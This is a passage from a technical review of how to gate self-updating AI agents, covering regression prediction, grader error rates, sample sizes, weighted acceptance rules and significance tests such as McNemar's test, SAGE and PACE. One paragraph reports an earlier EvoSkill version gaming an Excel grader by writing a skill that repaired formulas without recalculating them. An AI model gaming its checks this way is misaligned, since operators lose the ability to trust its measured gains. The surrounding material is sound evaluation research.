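| MBPP (code) | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

Each range covers the five updates. No signal worked everywhere. The new version's confidence was the best predictor on multiple choice and usually enough on grade-school maths. Likelihood drift and next-token divergence helped most often on harder maths and code, but for some updates they made the predictions worse. Combining signals rarely gave better predictions than the best single signal. The HumanEval results are especially uncertain because there were only 10 to 17 regressions per update.

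On MMLU-Pro, divergence between the answer probabilities mostly detects a regression after it has happened, because any change from a correct multiple-choice answer is a regression. Sheng and Lu therefore reported this signal's near-perfect scores, 0.94 to 1.00, separately.

These results are discouraging for an operator who wants to do less evaluation. The new version's confidence and all the comparisons require running the new version on every case, so using them could reduce grading but not the number of runs. Only the old version's signals are available before the new version is run, and the old version's confidence is close to guessing for several of the maths and code updates.

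Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In three examples, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the regressions, though they had chosen the signals after seeing the results. A gate that ran only the riskiest tenth of its cases would probably miss most regressions too. Running the riskiest cases first could still speed up rejections, because the gate could stop once the candidate had broken too many, but it would have to run all the cases before accepting a candidate.

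Sheng and Lu didn't study harness edits. Piao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to read each of 45 proposed skill edits and predict its effect. The predictions correlated weakly with the measured effect on spreadsheet tasks (0.39) and hardly at all on biomedical programming tasks, so edits still have to be tested by running them.

### Mistakes by the grader

Wang and Qi call whatever marks the runs a verifier, and they measure its strength by how well its verdicts agree with a trusted reference. They had a language model judge 80 runs of an airline agent, four on each of 20 tasks. The reference was a program that mainly checks the final state of the database. Their error rates imply these counts:

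| | Reference passes | Reference fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 30 | 4 |
| **Judge fails** | 8 | 38 |

The judge passed 4 of the 42 bad runs, a false-admit rate of 10%, and failed 8 of the 38 good ones, a false-reject rate of 21%. (These are errors about single runs, whereas a false acceptance is an error about a whole update.) Verifier strength is the Matthews correlation between the two sets of verdicts:

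strength = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 0.70

The numerator is the product of the two kinds of agreement minus the product of the two kinds of error. The denominator uses the row and column totals to keep the result between −1 and 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If 95% of the runs in a protected set are good, a grader that passes everything is 95% accurate, but Wang and Qi's measure gives it a strength of 0.

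A false admit hides a real regression, while a false reject makes the gate report one that didn't happen. Most runs on a protected set are good, so false rejects can easily outnumber the real regressions the gate finds. Suppose a candidate breaks 50 of 1,000 protected cases. At this judge's error rates, and assuming its errors are random, the gate would miss about 5 of the 50 and wrongly report about 200 of the other 950. If the judge instead rejects a case's good answers every time, that case never enters the protected set, and the gate loses coverage without raising a false alarm.

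The strength figure alone doesn't show which error is more common. A grader that compared the agent's actions with a reference list had a strength of 0.67, but it had 21% false admits and 12% false rejects, roughly the reverse of the judge's rates. With only 20 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

A grader can also stop working without any error message. On Wang and Qi's platform, a language model scored how varied a set of training examples was. In the deployed setting, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or more than 80%. It gave the same score when they deleted all the information about imbalance from the prompt. An easy way to test any grader is to remove the property it should judge and see whether the score changes.

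### Why 59 clean cases, and why they must be distinct

Wang and Qi calculate that showing a false-admit rate of at most 5% takes about 59 separate tasks that the reference fails, with no false admits among them. The same arithmetic applies to regressions on a protected set. If a candidate breaks 5% of what used to work, each randomly chosen case has a 95% chance of still passing, and n independent cases all pass with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so if all 59 pass, the operator can rule out a break rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

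The number of clean cases needed to rule out a given rate of breaks is roughly three divided by that rate. Ruling out 1% takes 299 clean cases, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Ruling out 5% takes 59 clean cases, or 93 cases if one break is allowed. A clean result on 20 cases, the low end of Anthropic's suggested starting size, rules out only rates above about 14%. Anthropic considers small sets adequate early on because changes to a new agent tend to have large effects, and says that mature agents may need larger sets.

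Running one task several times doesn't replace having more tasks. All four of the judge's false admits came from one task, and its eight false rejects came from two. The upper bound on the false-admit rate is 20% if each run counts as a case, but about 37% if each task does. If 20 tasks pass four runs each, treating the runs as 80 independent cases would give an upper bound of 3.7% instead of 14%. Repeats show how reliable the agent is on those 20 tasks but provide little evidence about other tasks.

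For the bound to hold, the cases must also be a random sample of the work the operator cares about, and the proposer must not have tuned its updates to them. Hand-picked rare cases are worth protecting, but they can't support an estimate for ordinary use. A bound for safety behaviour needs a separate set of 59 cases, or 299 if a 5% failure rate would be unacceptable.

### How a protected set goes wrong

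When the set has too few cases, a change can pass the tests and still draw complaints from users. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, that limited the length of its messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. The company later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction four days after release. Another change passed code review, automated tests and internal use, but made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

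Another sign is that verdicts depend on one or two cases. Huang and colleagues ran two gated systems, SkillOpt and SkillBoost, and every rejection was decided by two tasks or fewer, which is less than the number of tasks whose results varied between attempts. They conclude that it is better to accept every update and let the proposer reverse its mistakes. Their ungated system outperformed the two gated ones when the proposers had detailed feedback, but it also differed from them in three other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that dropping the gate helped.

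If a case has a wrong label, the gate protects a mistake and counts its correction as a regression. A case that capable agents never pass may have a wrong label. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench before a researcher found faults such as a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. It scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive harness. Wrong labels can also make better agents look worse. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation group METR in which the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. Anthropic recommends keeping a known correct solution for each case and reading the records of failed runs.

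A label can also go out of date, for example when a refund policy changes. The gate will then reject every candidate that adapts to the change. The sign of an outdated label is that unrelated candidates fail the same case in the same way, and a person who reads the answers prefers the new ones. Someone other than the agent should then replace the case and record why.

If the proposer can see the cases, scores on those cases rise much faster than scores on hidden ones. In Huang and colleagues' Excel experiment, the number of training tasks that the agent failed on all three attempts fell from 43 to 9 after two rounds of updates. The same count on the validation tasks fell from 47 to 38 in the first round and then stayed there. Overfitting can also be visible in the edits. Piao and colleagues found an edit that changed "create a summary file when one is required" into "always create one", which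 raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5.

Held-out cases don't help if the proposer exploits the grader. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 exploited an Excel grader that read each formula's stored result without recalculating it. It wrote a skill telling the agent to repair formulas but never recalculate them. The same grader would have scored the held-out cases, so their scores could not have exposed the problem, and someone had to read the skill or check the grader to find it.

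## How much gain should pay for a regression

Once a gate has counted the cases a candidate fixes and the cases it breaks, its acceptance rule decides how many fixes make up for a break. Rules come in four basic forms, which a gate can combine:

- A higher average: accept if fixes outnumber breaks, as a greedy gate does.
- A weighted net gain: accept if fixes exceed w times breaks, where the weight w is the number of fixes that one break cancels.
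- A cap: reject if the candidate breaks more than a set share of the cases the incumbent got right.
- An absolute veto: reject if the candidate breaks any case on a named list.

### Weights, caps and vetoes

A weight sets a minimum share of fixes among the discordant pairs. If that share is s, the share of breaks is 1 − s, and the rule becomes:

s > w(1 − s), so s(1 + w) > w, so s > w / (1 + w)

For an update to pass at a weight of 1, more than half of its discordant pairs must be fixes. That threshold rises to 60% at a weight of 1.5, two thirds at 2, and about 83% at 5. The candidate in the worked example fixed 80 cases and broke 50, so 61.5% of its discordant pairs were fixes. It passes at a weight of 1.5, with a net gain of 5 (80 − 1.5 × 50), and fails at 2, with a net loss of 20 (80 − 2 × 50). Its break-even weight is 80/50, or 1.6. Publishing the break-even weight with each update would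 let readers compare it with their own.

The weighted rule depends only on the ratio of fixes to breaks, so a candidate that fixes 8 cases and breaks 5 gets the same verdict as one that fixes 80 and breaks 50. A cap depends only on the number of breaks. The table gives the verdict under each of three rules for candidates to replace an incumbent that is right on 800 of 1,000 cases.

| Candidate | Higher average | Weight of 2 | Cap of 5% (40 breaks) |
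|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 80, breaks 50 | accept | reject | reject |
| Fixes 150, breaks 45 | accept | accept | reject |
| Fixes 10, breaks 8 | accept | reject | accept |
| Fixes 30, breaks 0 | accept | accept | accept |

A cap alone would accept a candidate that fixes nothing and breaks 8 cases, so the gate must also require a gain. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), a study of language-processing models, treated regression-free updating as a constrained optimisation problem, holding the negative flip rate at zero or below a constant. It then relaxed the constraint into a training method that has the new model imitate the old one. A gate can enforce the cap directly by counting regressions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar limit to a model that learns to abstain from unanswerable questions about images. It sets the threshold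 for abstaining by measuring, on held-out images, how many previously correct answers the model would lose.

A veto is a weight so large that no number of fixes can offset a break. Tayebati and colleagues' gate applies a veto to every case it replays, rejecting the rule if any of them drops by 0.05. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, veto only unsafe programs and allow a tolerance of 0.02 on other test scores. Wang and colleagues' *SAGE* combines a weight and a cap with a statistical test. Each case added to a veto list makes it more likely that a harmless update will be rejected because of noise, so the list should be short and limited to the most serious cases, such as safety failures.

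### Why a break can cost more than a miss

Träuble and colleagues derive the weight from costs. Their method maintains a large collection of stored predictions, such as photo tags, and decides for each one whether to replace the old label with a new model's answer. A negative flip has a cost and a positive flip has a benefit. If both labels are wrong, the method assumes that nothing is gained or lost. Replacing the label is worthwhile when:

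probability the new label is right / probability the old label is right > cost of a negative flip / benefit of a positive flip

The ratio on the right is the weight w. If w is 10, a 60% belief in the new label and a 10% belief in the old one would not be enough to change the tag. Most gates must accept or reject an update as a whole, so they apply w to the total fixes and breaks instead.

The ratio can exceed 1 because people learn where a system is reliable. They check or avoid the cases it tends to get wrong, so an old error may do little harm, but they act on the answers they trust, so a new error there can do more. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced this argument about machine-learning updates in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and tested it with a game.

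Bansal and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sort objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so the workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and lost 16 if wrong, or get a guaranteed correct answer that earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would also have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

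Each game had 150 rounds. After 75, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% in one of three ways. For one group, the errors stayed within the same category of objects. For another, a compatible update narrowed the errors, for example from all blue squares to only small ones. For the last group, an incompatible update made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right. Compatible updates improved the workers' results. With the incompatible update, workers did worse than if Marvin had not been updated, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

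When a trusted answer broke in this game, the worker went from gaining 4 cents to losing 16, a difference of 20 cents. A fix on an object the worker didn't trust was worth nothing until the worker noticed it, and 4 cents after that. A break therefore cost at least five times what a fix gained, so the weight was at least 5. Once the worker had learned to avoid the broken cases, each one cost only the 4 cents it used to earn, and the weight fell to 1.

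The factor of five comes from the high penalty the researchers chose for mistakes, so operators shouldn't copy it into a gate. But they can use the same calculation in other settings if they can estimate how much harm an error does when users trust it and how long users take to adjust. An agent that updates itself every day may not give users time to adjust.

Bansal and colleagues also built the weight into training. Their loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, is:

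new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right)

The penalty counts errors on cases the old model got right 1 + λ times as much as other errors, so setting λ to 1 resembles giving regressions a weight of 2. Two kinds of model were first retrained without the penalty on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, with the training set increased from 200 to 5,000 examples. All six updated models distinguished the outcomes better than their predecessors, but they got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old models had got right. With the penalty, logistic regression models kept more of those cases with little loss of performance, but the loss grew as the share kept approached 100%. A gate that allows no regressions therefore requires the largest sacrifice in performance.

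### When old and new errors should count equally

A weight above 1 on regressions favours the people the incumbent already serves well. In the worked example, the update would fix 80 cases per thousand and break 50. A gate with a weight of 2 rejects it, so 30 more cases per thousand fail than if the gate had accepted it. Suppose each case is a different patient who receives a single diagnosis. A missed illness does the same harm whether or not the old version would have caught it, and the patient had no chance to learn that version's habits. If the doctor hasn't learned them either, old and new errors should count equally. The gate can still give more weight to cases where errors do more harm, whether the update fixes or breaks them.

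Users who check every answer also lose less when an update breaks something. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matching faces in American Civil War photographs. Each person did eight searches, each with an old or a new face-recognition model picked at random. The new model's recall (the share of true matches it found) was 76%, against 54% for the old one. People could barely tell when the model had changed, judging correctly 48.9% of the time. Their own recall was 62.6% with the new model and 56.1% with the old one, and their precision was about 81% with both.

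In that task, people compared photographs side by side before declaring a match, and the frequent switching gave them little chance to learn either model's weaknesses. The result fits the case for equal weights. It doesn't contradict the Marvin experiment, because Mohanty and colleagues did not compare compatible and incompatible updates. They also had ten regular users of a photo-identification site try both models on ten photographs each. The users chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. One user reported a face that the old model ranked second and the new one didn't find.

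People may not notice when an update makes a system worse, and the harm lasts longer if they keep relying on it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, then choose whether to adopt an updated version. The analysis covered 280 participants, including some who saw no comparison and had to accept every update. Although the instructions warned that updates could make the agent worse, people who compared both versions on the grid they had just corrected rejected only 42.0% of harmful updates. People who compared them on a grid where their scores differed most rejected 72.7%. A human reviewer at a gate should therefore see the cases where the versions differ most, as well as the case that prompted the update.

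A weight above 1 makes most sense when the same person or program meets similar cases repeatedly and acts on the answers without checking them. This applies especially to programs, because a script that parses an agent's output will keep failing until someone rewrites it. If most users are new or check every answer, the weight should be close to 1.

### When a strict gate beats a loose one

The weight determines whether a particular update is good or bad overall. How strict the gate should be also depends on how many proposals are good, and on how well the gate tells them apart. Cheng and colleagues state the condition for the average change to be positive. A rejected proposal changes nothing, so only accepted ones count:

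P(good) × acceptance rate of good updates × mean gain > P(bad) × acceptance rate of bad updates × mean loss

In an invented example, a good update gains 2 points on average and a bad one loses 3. A loose gate accepts 90% of good updates and 40% of bad ones, while a strict gate accepts 40% of good updates and 2% of bad ones. If 30% of proposals are good, the loose gate's average result per proposal is 0.3 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 3 = −0.30 points. The same calculation gives the strict gate an average gain of about 0.20 points.

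| Share of proposals that are good | Accept everything | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.50 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| 90% | +1.50 | +1.50 | +0.71 |

Only the strict gate makes progress when most proposals are bad, but it loses more than half the available gain when most are good. The two gates do equally well when about 53% of proposals are good, so an operator who improves the proposer may need to loosen the gate.

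The condition compares a gate with never updating. To be worth running, a gate must also do better than accepting everything, so it must prevent more loss than the gain it blocks. At 90% good proposals, the loose gate prevents 0.18 points of loss and blocks 0.18 points of gain per proposal, so it has no net benefit even before counting the resources needed to run it. To estimate these quantities, an operator has to measure some rejected candidates on held-out cases too, because data on accepted candidates alone doesn't show how many good updates the gate blocks.

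Adding a second gate helps only if it catches different mistakes. If two loose gates make independent errors and a candidate must pass both, they accept 81% of good updates and 16% of bad ones. When 30% of proposals are good, this raises the average result from −0.30 to +0.15, but the average stays at −0.30 if both gates make the same errors. When Cheng and colleagues compared 479 proposals, tests visible to the agent wrongly passed 209. A score based on hidden tests wrongly passed 12, and requiring the visible tests as well didn't change any of the results.

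In their main experiment, neither gate was always better. An agent repaired short programs over 12 rounds and wrote itself a new skill after each round. The strict gate required a statistically supported gain on hidden tests and little or no loss elsewhere. The loose gate required only that average scores on visible tests rise on the current tasks and not fall on earlier ones. The researchers ran each gate on 27 task sequences with two kinds of memory. Shared memory gave the latest skill to every task, while separate memory gave each skill only to the type of task it came from. They counted an accepted update as harmful if the agent's score on a fixed set of hidden tasks then fell.

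| Gate | Separate memory: harmful / accepted | Separate memory: average score | Shared memory: harmful / accepted | Shared memory: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 / 63 | 0.848 | 6 / 12 | 0.785 |
| Loose | 11 / 287 | 0.884 | 71 / 151 | 0.744 |
| Accept everything | 24 / 321 | 0.871 | 168 / 324 | 0.696 |

An agent that never updated scored 0.793. With separate memory, few updates did harm, and the loose gate did best because it accepted over four times as many as the strict one. With shared memory, about half of all updates did harm, and the strict gate did best of the three, though no better than never updating. Half of the updates it accepted still did harm, because a skill could damage types of task that hadn't yet appeared in the gate's tests. Limiting where each skill applied raised the average score under every rule, and by more than switching between the strict and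 loose gates did with either kind of memory.

These results come from one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on generated tasks with known types. GPT-OSS-120B started with a higher score, and its score barely changed with either kind of memory. The strict gate accepted at most two of its updates across all 27 sequences.

### AgentDevel's release rule

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) bases its gate on fixes and breaks, modelled on how software companies release new versions. The system runs the incumbent on a development set, and a language model without access to the agent's prompt or code describes each failure by its symptoms. Scripts then group the symptoms, and the system writes one candidate aimed at the most common. It runs the candidate on the same set and compares the two versions case by case. The gate treats breaks as a serious risk and fixes as evidence of progress, and most fixes should involve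 the symptoms the candidate was meant to address. Zhang doesn't specify a weight or a cap, so another team couldn't reproduce the rule exactly.

The published decisions give some idea of the weight. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the gate accepted eight candidates and rejected three. One rejected candidate fixed 42 cases and broke 28, for a break-even weight of 1.5, and a greedy gate would have accepted it. The other two broke more than they fixed (15 against 9, and 3 against 2), so a greedy gate would also have rejected them. Among the accepted candidates, the lowest ratio was five fixes to two breaks. All 11 decisions are consistent with any weight from 1.5 to just under 2.5, but also with a 1% cap combined with a requirement for net gain. The gate may also have rejected the candidate with 42 fixes because only 41% of them matched the intended symptoms.

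Zhang also ran the system without its gate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Breaks on the development set rose from 18 to 95 and fixes from 214 to 230, while the final test score rose from 34.2% to 35.0%. If the gate caused these differences, it prevented 77 breaks but also prevented 16 fixes and lowered the test score by 0.8 percentage points.

However, the figures are inconsistent. Fixes minus breaks come to 196 with the gate and 135 without it, so the gated agent should have ended with the higher score on the development set, but Zhang reports 78.5% with the gate and 81.0% without. The gated agent's WebArena test score is also 35.5% in the main results but 34.2% in this comparison. The gap between 78.5% on the development set and about 35% on the test set suggests heavy overfitting, which the gate couldn't detect because it used the same cases as the proposer.

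The *AgentDevel* project page shows a better result, with 142 fixes and 3 breaks in 10,000 cases. These numbers don't appear in the paper and are probably an illustration. They imply that the incumbent was already right on 94.5% of cases, whereas the agents in the paper started at between 11% and 54%.

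## Testing whether a measured gain is real

The rules in the last section don't account for chance, which may cause some of the fixes and breaks they count. A gate with a statistical test accepts an update only if chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gain that large.

### Why a greedy gate accepts noise

If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the two differ on eight cases, each of those cases is equally likely to be a fix or a break. Fixes then outnumber breaks 36% of the time, and a greedy gate accepts the candidate whenever they do. A harmful candidate that breaks three cases for every two it fixes in the long run still passes about 17% of the time when it differs from the incumbent on ten cases.

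Results also flip between runs of an unchanged model. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same Qwen3-8B model twice on 200 maths problems with random sampling turned off. The second run got nine problems wrong that the first had solved, and solved six that the first had got wrong. If the runs had come in the opposite order, a greedy gate would have recorded a gain of 1.5 points. Most of the flips came from batching, in which a server processes several requests together, slightly changing the results. In a further test, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed with 64 requests in progress at once, but only 4 changed when the requests ran one at a time.

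The problem grows when the gate chooses among many candidates, because the one with the best score is often the luckiest. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran SkillOpt with DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA. SkillOpt's greedy gate accepted one of 20 edits because it raised the score on 100 selection cases by 0.8 points, but the score on 500 held-out questions fell by 6.2 points. The edit told the model to include qualifying phrases, which made its answers too long. In a simulation of 20 edits with no real effect, the best one typically appeared to gain 5.9 points, so a gain of 0.8 was very weak evidence that the edit helped.

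A second reversal in the same study probably had another cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, an accepted edit raised the selection score from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points. The model had scored 82.2 on the held-out questions with its original prompt. A random sample of 100 questions would almost never score 20 points lower, so the selection runs must have differed from the held-out runs in some way besides the random choice of questions. A significance test can't correct for that, because it is valid only if the test cases represent the real work.

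### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired right-or-wrong results dates from a 1947 paper by Quinn McNemar. It uses only the discordant pairs. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each pair is at best a fair coin toss between a fix and a break. The one-sided exact version of the test calculates the chance of getting at least as many fixes as the gate observed:

p = probability of at least f heads in m fair coin tosses

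Here f is the number of fixes and m is the number of discordant pairs. With five fixes and three breaks, 93 of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses have five or more heads, so p = 93/256, or 0.36. With eight fixes and no breaks, only one sequence has eight heads, so p = 1/256, or 0.004. A gate that requires p below 0.05 rejects the first candidate and accepts the second. A candidate needs at least five fixes to pass, because even four fixes and no breaks give p = 0.06.

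A p-value of 0.36 means that a useless candidate would do at least this well 36% of the time. It is not the probability that the candidate is useless, which also depends on how many of the proposer's ideas are good.

Many measured gains come from test sets too small to show whether they are real. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) optimised prompts for nine combinations of model and benchmark and counted the test questions that each new prompt fixed or broke. Seven of the nine combinations improved, but when McNemar's test is applied to their counts, only two of those gains reach p < 0.05. One had 10 fixes and no breaks, and the other had 12 fixes and 2 breaks. The other five gains may still be real, but the tests were too small to show it. For example, GPT-4o-mini had 31 fixes and 23 breaks on the MMLU knowledge benchmark, which gives p = 0.17.

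The 5% error rate applies to one candidate, chosen in advance and tested on independent cases that the proposer hasn't tuned it to. If a gate tests 20 useless candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *SAGE* and *PACE*, the two gates described next, limit the error rate for each comparison but not for a whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead divides one error budget among all the edits, which suits long series of updates.

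### SAGE: a weight, a cap and a test

SAGE, the gate that Wang and colleagues built for SkillOpt, accepts an edit only if it passes a weighted net gain, a cap on breaks and a significance test. The test is McNemar's with a biased coin, whose probability of heads is the break-even share for the chosen weight, w/(1 + w). At a weight of 1 the coin is fair. At a weight of 2 it lands heads two thirds of the time, and the candidate has to do convincingly better than two fixes per break. (The printed formula counts outcomes with more fixes than observed. It should count outcomes with at least as many, because the paper also states that p is 1 when there are no discordant pairs.)

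Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's greedy gate on five benchmarks and four models: DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6. Both gates used the same optimiser, number of proposals and token budget. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 settings and tied in the other, and its final score was higher in all 20.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Average rise in final score |
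|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced maths) | 27.5% to 39.4% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 38.7% to 45.6% | 0% | 12.8 points |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet edits) | 13.5% to 20.2% | 0% | 2.6 points |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5% to 9.6% | 0% to 5.1% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA (general questions) | 2.4% to 5.9% | 1.3% to 3.7% | 6.0 points |

With DeepSeek on LiveMath, the regression rate fell from 36.5% to 0% and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Scores rose by an average of 8.7 points over all 20 settings. A version with the paired comparison but no significance test gained 6.2 points, so the test accounted for the other 2.5.

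The fall in regressions can't explain all of the gain. On SearchQA with GLM-5.2, both gates had a regression rate of 2.4%, yet SAGE's final score was 8.4 points higher. On SpreadsheetBench, SAGE eliminated the greedy gate's regressions but raised the score by only 2.6 points. Once the gates make different decisions, the optimisers start from different skills and propose different edits, so chance could account for part of the gain.

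Wang and colleagues don't report the weight, cap, significance level or number of accepted edits, and they don't report any repeated runs. A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of 0%, although the higher scores show that SAGE accepted some. On four of the benchmarks, DeepSeek's scores with both gates match whole numbers of cases out of 82. If the test sets had only 82 cases, the rise on LiveMath was 12 cases. The direction of the results is consistent, but the size of the benefit is hard to judge without repeated runs.

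### PACE: betting on discordant pairs

McNemar's test needs a sample size fixed in advance. If a gate checks the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, it gets more than one chance to be fooled. PACE, ZayxShawn's gate, allows continuous checking by treating the comparison as a series of bets:

1. The gate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. It runs both versions on a case and skips the case if both are right or both are wrong.
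3. Before each discordant pair, it bets a fixed fraction b of its wealth that the pair will be a fix. A fix multiplies the wealth by 1 + b, and a break multiplies it by 1 − b.
4. It accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the cases run out first, it rejects the candidate.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the average wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the gate checks. The threshold is 1 divided by the accepted error rate, so an error rate of 1% requires a threshold of 100.

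By default, PACE bets half its wealth each time. Seven fixes in a row raise its wealth to 17.1, which is too low to accept an update, and an eighth raises it to 25.6, which is enough. PACE therefore needs at least eight more fixes than breaks, whereas McNemar's test can accept after five fixes.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own system prompts. The gate used 40 cases, and a separate set of 120 measured the true effect of each accepted change. In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt included a harmful instruction, and removing it gave a large, known gain on grade-school maths. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy gate accepted 3.4 changes per run, 42% of which brought no measured gain. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. Accuracy rose by 57 points with both gates, so PACE's benefit was fewer needless changes. With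 the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with the greedy gate, though the greedy gate's result varied widely between runs.

A paired test with a fixed number of cases did as well as PACE in both experiments, so the betting added no accuracy. The betting did reduce the number of evaluations, because it let PACE stop early. With the smaller model, PACE used 1,712 paired runs, compared with 2,080 for the greedy gate.

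In another experiment, no large gain was available and the models' answers to the same question varied. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and PACE accepted fewer than one. Of the changes the greedy gate accepted, 72% to 100% brought no measured gain. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 4.9 points under the greedy gate, while the larger models showed no clear loss.

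These two experiments are easy for a strict gate, because one has a gain of 57 points, which is obvious even on 40 cases, and the other has no real gain to miss. ZayxShawn also tried a planted gain of about 18 points. The greedy gate captured all 18 but accepted some harmful changes, and PACE captured 14. On 40 cases, 18 points is about seven more fixes than breaks, just short of the eight that PACE requires.

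### When the settings reject a real gain

These tests give different results for the candidate in the worked example, which had 80 fixes and 50 breaks in 1,000 cases. The table compares its record with three smaller ones. McNemar's test and SAGE's weighted test accept a candidate when p is below 0.05, and PACE accepts when its wealth reaches 20.

| Fixes, breaks | McNemar's test | Weighted test, w = 1.5 | PACE's final wealth, half-wealth bet |
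|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | p = 0.03 | p = 0.08 | 7.6 |
| 5, 3 | p = 0.36 | p = 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 8, 0 | p = 0.004 | p = 0.02 | 25.6 |
| 80, 50 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.40 | 0.11 |

McNemar's test accepts the candidate with 80 fixes and 50 breaks, because a useless candidate would do this well only about once in 200 tries. But the test counts a break and a fix equally. If each break counts as 1.5 fixes, the candidate has a net gain of 5, but p is 0.40, so the test at that weight rejects it. It still fails at a weight of 1.2, where p is about 0.06, although its break-even weight is 1.6. Requiring significance as well as a positive weighted gain therefore makes the gate stricter than the weight alone would. At a weight of 2, a candidate that breaks 50 cases needs 101 fixes for a positive net gain but about 133 to pass the test as well.

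PACE bets half its wealth on each discordant pair, so its wealth ends at 1.5⁸⁰ × 0.5⁵⁰, or about 0.11. A bet that large increases wealth in the long run only if more than 63% of the discordant pairs are fixes, and this candidate's share is 61.5%. Wealth might still reach 20 along the way if many fixes come early. That would happen in roughly 40% of random orderings, so shuffling the test set could change the verdict.

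With a smaller bet, the gate accepts the same candidate whatever order the pairs come in. Betting 23% of the wealth each time gives a final wealth of 1.23⁸⁰ × 0.77⁵⁰, or about 33. Any bet between about 15% and 31% leaves the final wealth above 20. The operator can set the bet for the size of gain expected, but choosing it after seeing the results would void the error guarantee. Betting half the wealth is best when 75% of discordant pairs are fixes. A gate can also adjust each bet using only earlier pairs.

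The number of cases matters as much as the test. With 1,000 cases and this candidate's true rates, McNemar's test would accept it about 84% of the time. With 100 cases, the expected result is eight fixes and five breaks (p = 0.29), and the test would accept the candidate only about one time in five. A rejection based on so few cases is therefore weak evidence about whether the update is good. A safeguard against a rare failure may never produce enough fixes to pass any of these tests, which is a particular problem for safety updates.

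### The winner's curse and the Bayes threshold

The strongest evidence against relying on these tests comes from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The winner's curse is the tendency of the best-scoring option to be worse than its score. In the study's model, a proposer writes several candidates in each round, and the gate scores them all against the incumbent on the same cases:

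measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate's own error

The candidates share an error because they all face the same incumbent. If the incumbent was lucky on these cases, every candidate looks worse than it is. The true gains vary around an average μ with standard deviation s, and the candidates' own errors have standard deviation e. The leading candidate's advantage over the average of its round then mixes ability and luck, and the real share is:

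s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are both 5 points, the highest-scoring of four candidates will appear about 7.3 points better than the average of its round, but only half of that advantage, about 3.6 points, will be real. Hu and Tang checked this in runs where they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out cases. With 16 selection cases, between 1% and 51% of the winner's advantage was real, depending on the setting.

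Requiring a positive measured gain makes the overstatement worse when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. A greedy gate, which accepts any positive measured gain, accepts this candidate 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain is 7.6 points too high on average.

The model also gives the best acceptance threshold for a single decision. Without shared error, the gate should accept the leading candidate if:

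measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

This Bayes threshold combines the measurement with prior knowledge of how good proposals usually are. If the average proposal has no effect, μ is 0 and a greedy gate is optimal. If most proposals are harmful, the gate should require a larger measured gain, especially when measurements are noisy or the candidates barely differ.

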